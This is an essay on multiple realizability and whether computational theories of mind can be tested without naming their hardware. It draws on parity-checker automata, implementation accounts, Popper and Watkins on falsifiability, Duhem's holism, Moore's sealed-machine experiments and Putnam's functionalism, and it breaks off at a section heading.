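# Multiple realizability and whether a computational theory of mind can be tested when its hardware is left unspecified

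## What it means for hardware to run a computation

Multiple realizability is the thesis that the same mental or computational state can occur in physically different systems. It matters most to computational theories of mind, on which remembering, seeing or reasoning consists in running a certain computation. Proponents describe the computation but usually don't specify the hardware, which here means any physical system that runs a computation, including a brain. Neurons run it in people, but silicon chips might run it too. Critics object that nobody can test such a theory, because whenever an investigator finds a system that doesn't fit, a defender can answer that some other system would.

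Whether the critics are right depends partly on what it takes for a physical system to run a computation, and a very small machine is enough to illustrate the issue.

### A machine with two states

A parity checker receives signals one at a time and reports whether the number so far is odd or even. It doesn't need to count. It needs two states, Even and Odd, and a table that fixes the next state and the report for every combination of state and input:

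| Present state | Input | Next state | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | no signal | Even | "even" |
| Even | signal | Odd | "odd" |
| Odd | no signal | Odd | "odd" |
| Odd | signal | Even | "even" |

The machine starts in Even, since zero is even. Suppose the inputs over four clock ticks are signal, nothing, signal, signal. The machine goes to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, which is correct because three signals have arrived.

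An abstract machine of this kind, with a fixed number of states and a table of which state follows which, is a finite-state automaton. In *What is Functionalism?* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block used a parity checker to explain what a mental state might be. As an exercise for engineering students, a lecture in the University of Washington's *More Moore/Mealy machines* implements the parity checker's table with one flip-flop, a circuit that holds one of two values.

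But nothing in the table mentions circuits. Here are three other ways to build it.

A relay is a switch operated by an electric current. In one kind, each pulse moves the contact to the opposite side, where it stays when the current stops. If the contact starts on the left, a lamp wired to the right side lights up to indicate an odd number of pulses.

Another example is a water valve on a ratchet. Each jet of water that hits a paddle turns the valve one notch, and each notch switches a steady trickle between the left basin and the right.

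A clerk with a coin could also keep track of whether a bell has rung an even or odd number of times. The coin starts heads up, and the clerk turns it over whenever the bell rings and otherwise leaves it alone. At every tick he calls out "even" for heads and "odd" for tails. He can do this without knowing what the coin is for.

| In the abstract table | Relay | Water valve | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
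| Even | contact on the left | trickle into left basin | coin shows heads |
| Odd | contact on the right | trickle into right basin | coin shows tails |
| Signal | pulse of current | jet on the paddle | bell |
| Report "odd" | lamp lit | water falling on the right | clerk calls "odd" |

### Mapping and implementation

Each of the three right-hand columns gives a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to computational states. A mapping leaves out nearly everything about the hardware. For example, the relay's contact passes through every position between left and right and never rests in exactly the same spot twice, so "contact on the left" covers a range of positions. The mathematician Alan Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another, and that treating a light switch as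 simply on or off is "a convenient fiction".

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it runs. This relation needs explaining because, as *Computational Implementation* (2016) points out, desktop computers and brains exist in space and time and have causes and effects, while computational models do not. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) connects the two by requiring that the causal relations among the system's physical states mirror the formal relations among the automaton's states.

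The mapping can cover inputs and outputs as well as states. A system then implements the table if it meets the following condition for every row. Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to the row's present state and receives a physical input that maps to the row's input, the state and input together reliably cause it to enter a physical state that maps to the row's next state and to produce an output that maps to the row's report.

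Block has an example that shows why the words "every row" and "whenever" matter. Someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits, and shouts "one" again. Afterwards, they pair the bucket's physical condition at the first shout with Even, its condition at the second with Odd, and the heat it gave off each time with the right report. On paper, the bucket has now gone through the parity checker's states in the correct order. But it lacks the counterfactuals, the facts about what it would have done had its input or state been different. If nobody had shouted the first time, a parity checker would have stayed in Even. Nothing guarantees that the bucket would have done the same, because the pairing covers only what actually happened. The relay does have the counterfactuals, since at any tick when no pulse came, a pulse would have moved the contact.

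Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a "simple mapping account", which requires only that the sequence of physical states match the sequence of computational states, and stricter accounts that add conditions about counterfactuals, causes or dispositions. Nobody can test the claim that a brain runs a certain computation without first settling what would count as running it.

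### Programs and universal machines

The water valve can perform only one computation, and a plumber would have to rebuild it to make it perform another. Turing (1936) showed in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that a single machine can perform different computations without being rebuilt.

Turing based his machine on a person calculating on squared paper. Like the parity checker, a Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions, but it also has a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. For each combination of condition and scanned symbol, a table specifies whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square along, and which condition it is in next. Because the tape never runs out, a Turing machine can do things that an automaton with only a fixed number of states cannot, such as checking whether a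 message of any length reads the same backwards.

Turing's decisive step was to treat the table itself as something that can be written on a tape. His code turns the table for a machine that prints 0 1 0 1 and so on forever into a 47-digit whole number beginning 3133253117. He then worked out the table for another machine, which starts with a coded description of any such machine on its tape, looks up each step in the description, and prints what the described machine would have printed. This universal machine can run any program, given enough memory and time. A program here is the coded table the machine is given to run.

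The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that ordinary computers are universal machines with finite memory, so they can mimic any Turing machine only until they run out of it. In 1950 Turing put the capacity of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits, which gives it 2^165,000 possible states. The parity checker needs one binary digit. A phone loaded with the checker's four rows becomes another parity checker, with Even and Odd as levels of charge in a memory cell.

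There is a known general method for building a machine to run any computation that someone can write out as a table. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have stored numbers on wheels and cards without electricity, but it is the same kind of machine as the Manchester machine. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is a very superficial similarity, and that anyone comparing them should look for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

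### From valves to minds

Multiple realizability is easy to establish for the parity checker, by building one version with a relay and another with a valve. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) collects several stranger cases from other writers, including logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Schweizer adds a Turing machine that uses beer cans for the symbol "1" and rolls of toilet paper for the tape.

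The matter is less simple for mental states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines multiple realizability as one cognitive kind having more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer. Its example is memory, for which people rely on the hippocampus and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. Not every physical difference is relevant; a difference in color between two relays, for example, would not count. An investigator therefore has to show that the bee and the person share the same kind of memory and that their hardware differs in a relevant way. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists treat this as an empirical question.

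Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, whatever the hardware is made of. The role covers what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states with mousetraps and contrasts them with diamonds. A diamond has to be carbon, so a crystal of cubic zirconia is not a diamond even if it is equally hard and clear, whereas a mousetrap only has to catch mice. Block illustrates the form of a functional definition with a deliberately silly theory, on which pain is the state that is caused by sitting on a tack and that causes anxiety and saying "ouch". Such a definition doesn't require anything physical. Block notes that an immaterial soul could operate the parity checker, as long as it followed the table. Computational functionalism is narrower, since it takes the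 causal role to be a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion in the literature to writers who conflate the broad view with the narrow one. Hilary Putnam's arguments in the 1960s did most to bring the computational version into philosophy.

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any device that processes information: what it computes and why, by which steps, and in what hardware. His example was a cash register. It adds prices because addition fits the rules of shopping, where the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The steps might be to write the prices in ordinary numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The hardware might be wires and transistors, or a child with a pencil who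 follows the same steps. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, although he added that some procedures suit some hardware better than others. The parity checker illustrates how loose the connection can be. It can determine whether the number of signals is odd or even by flipping between two states at each signal, or by keeping a full tally and dividing by two at the end, and either procedure could be carried out by a relay circuit or by a clerk at a desk.

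### What could count against the theory?

Suppose someone claims that a sealed box with a wire going in and a lamp on top runs the parity checker. We can easily test this claim by switching the box on and sending three signals. If the lamp stays dark, the claim is wrong. Now suppose the claim is only that something runs the parity checker. A dark lamp on this box would not refute that claim, because another box might run the parity checker.

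A computational theory of mind can specify the hardware or leave it unspecified. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, then proposed another after evidence, mainly from experiments on human perception, persuaded them that the brain doesn't use the first. The first proposal could fail because it was about human brains, so researchers knew where to look for evidence. If a theory specifies the computation but not the hardware, it is an open question whether the theory is falsifiable, meaning whether any possible observation would contradict it.

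The difficulty grows when the theorist also assumes that the theory holds for every system that runs the computation, whatever the hardware. This idea, here called the "universality assumption", has been expressed in different ways and under different names. Chalmers's "computational sufficiency" is the claim that there is a class of automata such that anything implementing one of them will have a mind. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) uses "substrate-independence" for the idea that the same mind could exist in neurons, chips or more exotic media. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critical paper, describes computational functionalism as the view that implementing the appropriate computation gives a system mentality. Chris Eliasmith, in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, uses "multiple realizability" for the idea that the requirements for being a mind don't depend on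 any particular physical make-up.

Multiple realizability is a weaker claim than the universality assumption, which says that any hardware running the right program supports the same mental capacities. If neurons and silicon can both support memory, then memory is multiply realizable, even if beer cans can't support it however faithfully they run the program. The universality assumption rules out that possibility.

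It is also easy to mistake the universality assumption for universal realizability, the claim that every sufficiently complex physical system already runs every computation. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. In terms of the parity checker, the universality assumption would be that anything running the table has whatever goes with running it, be it a relay or a clerk. Universal realizability would mean that the desk, the wall and the clerk's sandwich are running it too. With *C* for a computation and *M* for a mental state, the two claims are:

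- Universality assumption: for every system *x*, if *x* runs *C*, then *x* has *M*.
- Universal realizability: for every sufficiently complex system *x* and every computation *C*, *x* runs *C*.

Universal realizability is the claim that every physical system runs every computation. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that running the right computation is enough for a mind, but the two together imply that a rock has a mind. Chalmers wants computation to play a central part in explaining the mind, so he argues against universal realizability. He requires that a system would also have gone through the right states if its inputs or earlier states had been different, and Block's bucket doesn't meet this requirement. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses the underlying worry as a "triviality problem". The problem is that one can almost always find some mapping from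 the states of a physical system to those of an automaton.

The two claims also make testing difficult in different ways. If universal realizability is true, no one can find a brain that fails to run the proposed computation, because everything runs it. If it is false, the bucket and the wall don't run the computation, and a given brain may or may not run it. But a theorist who never said which hardware the theory was about can still deny that a brain that doesn't run it counts against the theory.

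## Why "some machine could run it" cannot be refuted (1934–1958)

If a theorist doesn't specify the hardware, the only claim left to defend is that something, somewhere, runs the program. Such claims are much older than computers. Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, worked out how far evidence can support or refute them. The German original appeared in Vienna in the autumn of 1934, two years before Turing described his universal machine.

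An existential statement is a claim that something of a certain kind exists, with no limit on where or when. One of Popper's examples is "There are white ravens". Finding one would verify the statement, but seeing only black ravens wouldn't refute it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future included.

Laws of nature, by contrast, can be refuted but not verified. Popper restated the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine in a particular place would refute the law, but no number of failed inventions could verify it. He counted a theory as empirical only if some observation could contradict it, so he classed bare existential statements as "metaphysical", by which he did not mean nonsensical or even false.

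In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (April 1957), the philosopher John Watkins used probabilities to illustrate the difficulty. If a mermaid lives in a region you can explore completely, you will find her with probability 1. If you can explore only a random tenth of the region, the probability falls to 0.1. It keeps falling as the region grows, and once the region has no boundary, the statement that a mermaid exists gives you no reason to expect her anywhere you look. By contrast, you can test the statement "There's a man in my room" by checking the room.

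Popper himself raised the obvious objection that chemists were doing science when they predicted that certain elements exist. His example was hafnium, element 72. All attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The bare claim that the element existed had not helped, because chemists needed Bohr's theory to know what to look for. In a footnote to the English edition, Popper added that an existential statement is unfalsifiable only in isolation. As part of a larger theory, it can make the whole theory easier to test.

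### Three claims about one program

Let *T* be a theory of cognition written out as a program. People who argue about such theories can easily slide between three claims:

- Existence claim: some hardware *h* runs *T*.
- Brain claim: this brain runs *T* under mapping *m*.
- Universality assumption: everything that runs *T* has cognition.

The existence claim has the same form as "There are white ravens", but its defender doesn't have to search for an example, because Turing's universal machine provides a way to make one. Anyone can prove the claim by loading *T* onto a computer with enough memory. The brain need not be a universal machine for this to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most Turing machines aren't programmable, and that people who think the mind computes don't usually claim that the mind is programmable.

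The existence claim could still fail in two ways. *T* might not be computable. For instance, it follows from Turing's 1936 results that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *T* might also need more memory than the physical world has room for. Neither failure has much to do with psychology. Evidence that people do nothing like *T* would not affect whether some machine could run it. The existence claim also holds for bad theories, such as one that says people recall every shopping list backwards, because a laptop could run a program that does this.

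Some machine could run nearly any theory that a psychologist is likely to write down, so the fact that a machine could run a particular theory is no evidence for it.

### Statements with both "all" and "some"

Theorists usually want to make claims about more than one brain, such as that every human brain runs *T* under some mapping. Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements and argued that observers can neither verify nor refute them. His main example is "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". A chemist can't verify it without testing every substance, and can't refute it because a substance that hasn't dissolved in any liquid so far might dissolve in the next one.

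He arranged statements in a series, which looks like this with a few examples filled in:

| Form | Example | Can observers verify it? | Can observers refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something in a named place | This relay's contact is on the right | yes | yes |
| Everything | All ravens are black | no | yes |
| Something, somewhere | There are white ravens | yes | no |
| For everything, something | Every substance has a solvent | no | no |

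Not every statement that contains "all" and "some" belongs in the bottom row. Watkins compared "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". If a mother is someone to whom a person was once joined by an umbilical cord, an investigator knows how to look for her, and could refute the first statement by tracing someone's life back to a test tube. The second statement provides no way to look for a soul-mate, so a lonely person is no evidence against it.

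We can verify that "for every computable theory there is some machine that runs it" because Turing showed how to construct the machine, and programmers use his method every day. The claim that "every brain runs *T* under some mapping" gives no method for finding the mapping. If an investigator tries a hundred mappings on a brain and none of them works, the claim could still be true, because an untried mapping might work.

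Watkins thought such statements had content. The solvent claim is compatible with "Gold has never been observed to dissolve", but it contradicts "Gold is insoluble", so a chemist who believes it will keep looking for solvents. He compared doctrines of this kind to the belief that a house is haunted. A rustle in the night supports that belief, but a quiet night doesn't count against it because the ghosts may be invisible. He called these "haunted-universe" doctrines and gave determinism as an example that has been good for science, because people who hold it keep looking for causes. "The brain runs some program" could likewise be useful without being testable.

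Carl Hempel, whose solvent example Watkins had borrowed, replied the following year in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958). He pointed out that some statements with both "all" and "some" are falsifiable, and that others become so when combined with a further hypothesis. The statement "Either every box on this shelf is a parity checker, or some box is broken" has the same structure as one of his examples. Finding a box that gives wrong answers does not refute this statement alone, but it does refute the statement combined with "No box is broken".

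Hempel also insisted that if evidence can confirm a statement, other evidence can disconfirm it. This seems right. If gold had resisted a thousand solvents, a sensible chemist would begin to doubt that any solvent could dissolve it, even though no contradiction had turned up. Watkins's argument is therefore strongest as an argument about refutation. It doesn't show that confidence should stay the same after a long run of failed mappings.

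In *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, which considers the economic theory of utility, Mongin says the usual contrast between "all" and "some" statements arises when there are infinitely many things to examine. If only six solvents existed, a chemist could test the claim that some solvent dissolves a substance by trying all six, and would refute it if none did.

### What could refute the brain claim

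The claim about the brain names hardware and a mapping, so it should be possible to get it wrong. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people listening to a series of tones track whether the number so far is odd or even by running the parity checker. The psychologist names a group of neurons and maps slow firing to Even and fast firing to Odd. The proposal also needs timing and a basic operation, so suppose that each change of state takes 50 milliseconds and that the operation is one flip per tone, with no counting.

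Now there are several predictions to test. After three tones half a second apart, the neurons should be firing fast. If the tones are 30 milliseconds apart, listeners should lose track, because each new tone arrives before the last flip is over. Listeners should also answer as quickly after forty tones as after four, since they aren't keeping a count.

Without the timing, mistakes at 30 milliseconds wouldn't count against the proposal. Without the basic operation, slow answers after forty tones wouldn't count against it either, because the listener might be keeping a tally instead. Without the mapping, the psychologist could explain slow firing after three tones by saying that slow firing means Odd, or that the relevant neurons are somewhere else.

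The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He held that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own. Predictions always come from a group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Duhem first raised the idea well before his book on physical theory, and *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) traces it to an 1894 article.

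One of his cases concerns polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a polarized ray run parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands parallel to a reflecting surface. He ran the experiment, found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also assumed, among other things, that brightness depended on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness depended on the average potential energy instead.

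Popper put the same point in logical form. In the psychologist's case, let *A* stand for the timing, the basic operation and everything assumed about the recording equipment, and let *p* be the prediction:

1. If *T*, *m* and *A* are all true, then *p* is true.
2. *p* is false.
3. So *T*, *m* and *A* are not all true.

Nothing in the third line singles out *T*. A defender can always blame *m*.

Poincaré's repair was much like a change of mapping, because he kept the theory and changed the rule about which physical quantity counts as brightness. But he named the new quantity, so other physicists could derive predictions from the repaired theory. A psychologist who says "then slow firing means Odd" has also named the new mapping, and can test it on the next tone. If the psychologist says only that some other mapping must be right, there is nothing to test. Popper wanted a theory to be definite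 enough for anyone to recognize a new assumption as a revision. If the theorist never specified a mapping, no new mapping counts as a revision, and the theorist can keep the theory after any number of failed predictions.

Hypotheses can be tested even though they come in groups. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that readers such as Adolf Grünbaum misread Duhem as claiming that one can always save a hypothesis by changing something else. An experiment may not show which hypothesis in the group is wrong, but that doesn't mean every hypothesis can be saved by a good repair elsewhere.

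Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem thought physicists would "undoubtedly" have found a version of the theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to try. Whether a computational theorist can always save a theory by finding another mapping depends on how strictly implementation is defined, which is the subject of the dispute over Searle's wall.

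Duhem also compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, whereas a watchmaker can remove the wheels and examine them one at a time. An investigator who can observe only a person's answers is in the doctor's position, but knowing which neurons are supposed to do what brings the investigator a little closer to the watchmaker, because those neurons can be recorded separately.

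### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore studied an even more restricted investigator. In his paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", an experimenter has a finite-state automaton in a sealed box and can only send in signals and read the outputs. Moore asked how much the experimenter could find out about the table inside.

He proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some different machine would have produced the same outputs, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

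To see why, suppose a box has a lamp that should be lit after an odd number of signals and dark after an even number. An experimenter sends ten signals, and the lamp is correct after each one. The box might contain a parity checker. But it might also contain an eleven-state machine that counts signals from zero to ten, lights the lamp at the odd numbers, and then stays at ten with the lamp dark. This machine would fail on the eleventh signal, but a twelve-state machine that stops at eleven would not. However many signals the experimenter sends, a slightly larger machine of this kind would still pass.

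Another, more encouraging theorem shows that a finite experiment can identify a machine if three conditions hold. The experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, the machine can get from any of its states to any other, and for every two states some sequence of inputs would produce different outputs. The experiment can then distinguish the machine from all others that meet the same conditions.

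The parity checker meets both conditions. Say the experimenter knows that the box has at most two states and that the lamp depends only on the state. Four clock ticks are then enough:

| Tick | Input | Lamp afterwards | Row of the table this settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none yet | dark | none yet |
| 1 | no signal | dark | dark state, no signal: stays dark |
| 2 | signal | lit | dark state, signal: goes to lit |
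| 3 | no signal | lit | lit state, no signal: stays lit |
| 4 | signal | dark | lit state, signal: goes to dark |

The reasoning depends on the limit of two states. By the second tick the lamp has been both dark and lit, so the box has at least two states. Since it has at most two, one state is dark and the other is lit, and from then on the lamp shows which state the box is in. A table for such a box can be filled in 64 ways, because each of its four rows has two possible next states and the lamp can be dark or lit in each state. If the box starts in the first state listed, the four ticks eliminate all but one of these tables.

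If the limit is three states, this test is too short. A box that goes from dark to lit to dark and then gets stuck would pass it, because it fails only at the third signal. But any machine with at most *n* states that isn't equivalent to the parity checker will give a wrong reading within *n* ticks on some sequence of inputs. An experimenter who can reset the box can therefore rule out every such machine by trying every sequence of *n* ticks. For a limit of ten states, this takes 1,024 runs of ten ticks each. If the number of states has no limit, no number of runs is enough.

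This is a precise model of what a theorist gains by specifying the hardware. The experimenter can't learn the limit on the number of states by watching the lamp, and has to get it another way, for example by knowing that the box contains a single relay. With that limit, whether some other machine could be doing this becomes a question about a finite list, as the question about solvents would be if there were only six. Facts about a brain's memory, speed and basic operations would restrict the list of possible programs in the same way.

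It illustrates the principle but isn't a practical way to test people. The number of runs doubles with each state added to the limit, so the test would be hopeless even for the Manchester computer. The theorem also provides no way to distinguish machines that always behave alike. If a three-state box has two states that both act exactly like Odd, someone would have to open it to distinguish it from the two-state version, because no experiment from outside can.

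### Testing the universality assumption

The universality assumption has the form of a law, so a single system that runs *T* without cognition would refute it. An investigator could establish that a system runs *T* in the way just described, by fixing a mapping and checking the predictions, but it is unclear how anyone could establish that it has no cognition.

One could define cognition as running *T*, which would make the assumption true by definition and rule out any counterexample. A critic could instead define cognition as something only neurons have. Running *T* on a laptop would then make the assumption false, but nobody would learn anything from either result.

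It is better to test behavior. Suppose *T* is a theory of memory, and cognition here means being able to remember things as people do. If a laptop runs *T* but can't recall a list that any adult could, then running *T* isn't enough for cognition. A behavioral test can therefore refute the universality assumption for a particular program.

But if the laptop passes, beer cans running the same program must also pass, given enough time, because *T* fixes the outputs. The test can't distinguish one kind of hardware from another, so it tests whether *T* is a good program but not the claim "whatever the hardware". Testing that claim requires a sign of cognition that neither the program nor the choice of hardware settles in advance. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that having a mind involves more than giving the right answers, though not much of one for the ability to tell odd from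 even, which arguably involves nothing more.

### Must every theory of the mind be computational?

Some computationalists make a more cautious claim. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* distinguishes strong computationalism, which holds that the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, which holds that any adequate scientific theory of cognition must be computational even if minds aren't literally computers. The paper argues that the weak version follows from the universality of computation. Any process that obeys rules can be expressed as a computation, and cognition transforms representations according to rules, so cognition can always be modeled computationally.

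Turing proved that his universal machine can imitate every Turing machine, but not that it can imitate every physical process. According to the paper, computationalists usually rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that a Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically possible process. The paper treats this thesis as an empirical assumption, so weak computationalism could be false.

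The paper gives some ways in which the claim that some machine could run the mind might be false. Thinking could be a continuous process, bound up with the body and its surroundings, that no step-by-step computation captures without losing something essential. Or minds might do things that no Turing machine can do. Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of certain statements that no algorithm could establish. Solomon Feferman and others replied that mathematicians make mistakes and that nobody has shown they have this ability. Some mathematical models describe machines that can do more than Turing's, but these machines often need infinite precision, unlimited time or exotic physics.

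No finite record of what a person did can contradict weak computationalism, the claim that there is some program for every cognitive process. A program could reproduce any such record, if only by listing every input next to the response. This puts weak computationalism in the bottom row of Watkins's series, with the solvent claim. A well-tested physical theory on which brains do something uncomputable would contradict weak computationalism, just as "Gold is insoluble" contradicts the solvent claim, but no such theory is currently available.

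Even if weak computationalism is true, it may not be a discovery about minds. The argument from universality applies equally to thunderstorms, which also obey rules. Meteorologists model storms on computers, but hardly anyone concludes that a storm is computing. To make a claim about people that could be refuted, a psychologist has to say which program they run, how much memory it has and what it can do in a single step.

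## Functionalism separates the mind from its hardware (1960–1997)

Philosophers dropped the hardware from their theories of the mind because they expected the evidence to go against any theory that included it, not because they wanted to protect their theories from evidence.

In the late 1950s several materialists proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Pain, for instance, might be the firing of nerve fibers called C-fibers. Hilary Putnam started out close to this view. In 1958 he and Paul Oppenheim hoped that scientists would reduce learning and intelligence to the activity of networks of neurons. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traces how Putnam came, in under ten years, to the view that pain is a state in a machine's table, and that things other than brains could run that table.

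### Putnam's robots

In "Minds and Machines" (1960), Putnam pointed out that an engineer can describe a Turing machine with a blueprint of its parts, while a logician can describe it by writing out its machine table. He suggested that psychologists could also describe people in two ways, either physically or by giving the laws by which one mental state follows another, with the "physical realization, if any, unspecified".

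Putnam wanted to show that the old puzzle about mind and body is a puzzle about words, because it would come up for robots too. He wasn't yet offering a theory of the mind. Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, retells the story with robots that can report some of their own states but don't fully know what is inside them. They discover that whenever a robot is in state A, its flip-flop 105 is on. Robot philosophers then argue over whether being in state A simply is having flip-flop 105 on, with the same arguments human philosophers use about pain and C-fibers. Putnam wrote that anyone who relies on one of these arguments to separate mind from body must be ready to "hug the souls of Turing machines to his philosophical bosom".

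The story only works if robots could share human psychology. Hensel summarizes Putnam's strategy on this point as a challenge to produce a psychological theory that is true of people but false of the robots. If a critic produces one, Putnam builds a robot that fits it, and the exchange can repeat forever. This challenge restates the existence claim. Putnam could meet it for any computable theory, but doing so wouldn't show that the theory was true of people.

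In 1960 Putnam doubted that a complete theory of this kind was possible. According to Piccinini, he thought classical psychology had failed for empirical reasons, since human mental states form a less causally closed system than a Turing machine's states do. For example, a fever or a blow to the head can change what a person thinks next, though neither is a mental state. Evidence could count for or against that claim, but Putnam soon moved away from it. By 1964 he was arguing for a conditional version of the universality assumption: if the brain is simply a neural net with a certain program, a robot with a similar net of flip-flops "would have exactly the same psychology as a human".

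In another paper from these years, Putnam gave an early argument that evidence can't settle which program the mind runs. He thought a Turing machine could imitate, as closely as anyone likes, an automaton with random transitions and time delays, and concluded that "mere empirical data" couldn't decide which of the two the brain is. Piccinini complains that Putnam never explained why this followed, and it doesn't seem to. The data look insufficient only while the speed of the hardware is left unspecified. If the Turing machine needs a thousand basic steps for each of the automaton's, an investigator who knows how long a basic step takes in the brain can tell them apart.

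### The octopus argument

Putnam made his own proposal in 1967, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). The proposal uses probabilistic automata, which are like the parity checker except that the table gives a probability for each possible next state. Putnam's "Description" of an organism is a true statement that it has states that lead to one another, and to movements, with the probabilities in a particular table. Neurons don't appear in the table. Putnam proposed that being in pain is a functional state of the whole organism, specified through such a table, and argued that this was more plausible than the brain-state theory.

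According to the brain-state theory, every creature in pain is in the same physical and chemical state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must therefore all be capable of being in it. Brain-state theorists make the same claim about every other mental state, so a single counterexample would refute them. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but their hunger corresponds to different brain states, then "the brain-state theory has collapsed", Putnam wrote. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that someone could find such a case.

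This test is clear because it specifies two animals and what to look for in them. Putnam admitted that the result could go the other way. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly identical structures, although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might always arrive at the same physical state for pain too. Putnam was predicting a result without having compared any brains, and the serious search for real cases came decades later.

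Putnam also anticipated that a brain-state theorist might try to keep the theory by defining a single physical state as "either the octopus's state or the mammal's state." He called this ad hoc and said nobody had to take it seriously.

David Lewis offered a better answer in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he compared the problem to a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "The winning number is 03" and "The winning number is 61" look inconsistent until we learn that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain could be one state in human nervous systems and another in mollusc ones. Physicists already accept that temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something different in a solid or a plasma.

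Lewis's version is easier to test than the original. "Pain in humans is the firing of C-fibers" specifies the hardware, and it could be false regardless of what happens in an octopus. But it doesn't answer the functionalists' question of what a person and an octopus in pain have in common.

### What would refute Putnam's own hypothesis?

Putnam spelled out his hypothesis about pain in four clauses:

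1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every organism that can feel pain has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with that Description is in pain exactly when it receives some of them.

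Nothing could refute clause 1. Putnam himself called it "empty", since he thought everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. Most of the hypothesis's testable content must therefore come from clause 2, which depends on what "of a certain kind" means.

Putnam partly described the organization an organism needs to feel pain. The organism should have something like preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body, which it strongly prefers not to receive signals from. An animal that felt pain but couldn't learn would count against this list. But Putnam said only that the organization "probably" had to include preferences and learning, so he could have shortened the list and kept the hypothesis.

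Putnam conceded that the hypothesis was "admittedly vague" but thought the brain-state theory was vaguer still. He said that to make clauses 2 and 4 precise, psychologists would need a "normal form", a standard way of writing psychological descriptions of different species. Someone could then check whether the part that matters for pain is the same in a human table and an octopus table. Putnam didn't have a normal form but hoped that psychology would eventually provide one.

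This makes his treatment of his opponents look a little unfair. He said that if brain-state theorists allowed states other than physical and chemical ones, their hypothesis would be "completely empty" until they specified which states they meant. But "pain is some functional state or other" is no easier to refute than "pain is some brain state or other", because someone has to name the state before either claim can be refuted.

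Putnam observed that people judge whether an animal such as an octopus is hungry or thirsty by its behavior, and wouldn't call an animal thirsty if it never seemed to be trying to drink. All thirsty animals will therefore seem to have roughly similar functional organization, whatever their brains are like. Putnam counted this in favor of his hypothesis, but some of the similarity is automatic, because an animal that behaved differently would not have been classed as thirsty.

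One of Putnam's own examples against behaviorism shows that behavior alone can't settle the matter. He imagined two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut, so that neither can move. Only one still has working pain fibers. The two behave identically, but only that one can feel pain. An investigator would have to look inside them to confirm the difference.

The fairest test of functionalism would copy the octopus argument by looking for a mental state that two creatures share even though their functional organization differs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued in 1988 that systems in different computational states can share a mental kind. Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, holds Putnam largely responsible for the demise of the doctrine he had founded.

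### A precise version, and why it failed

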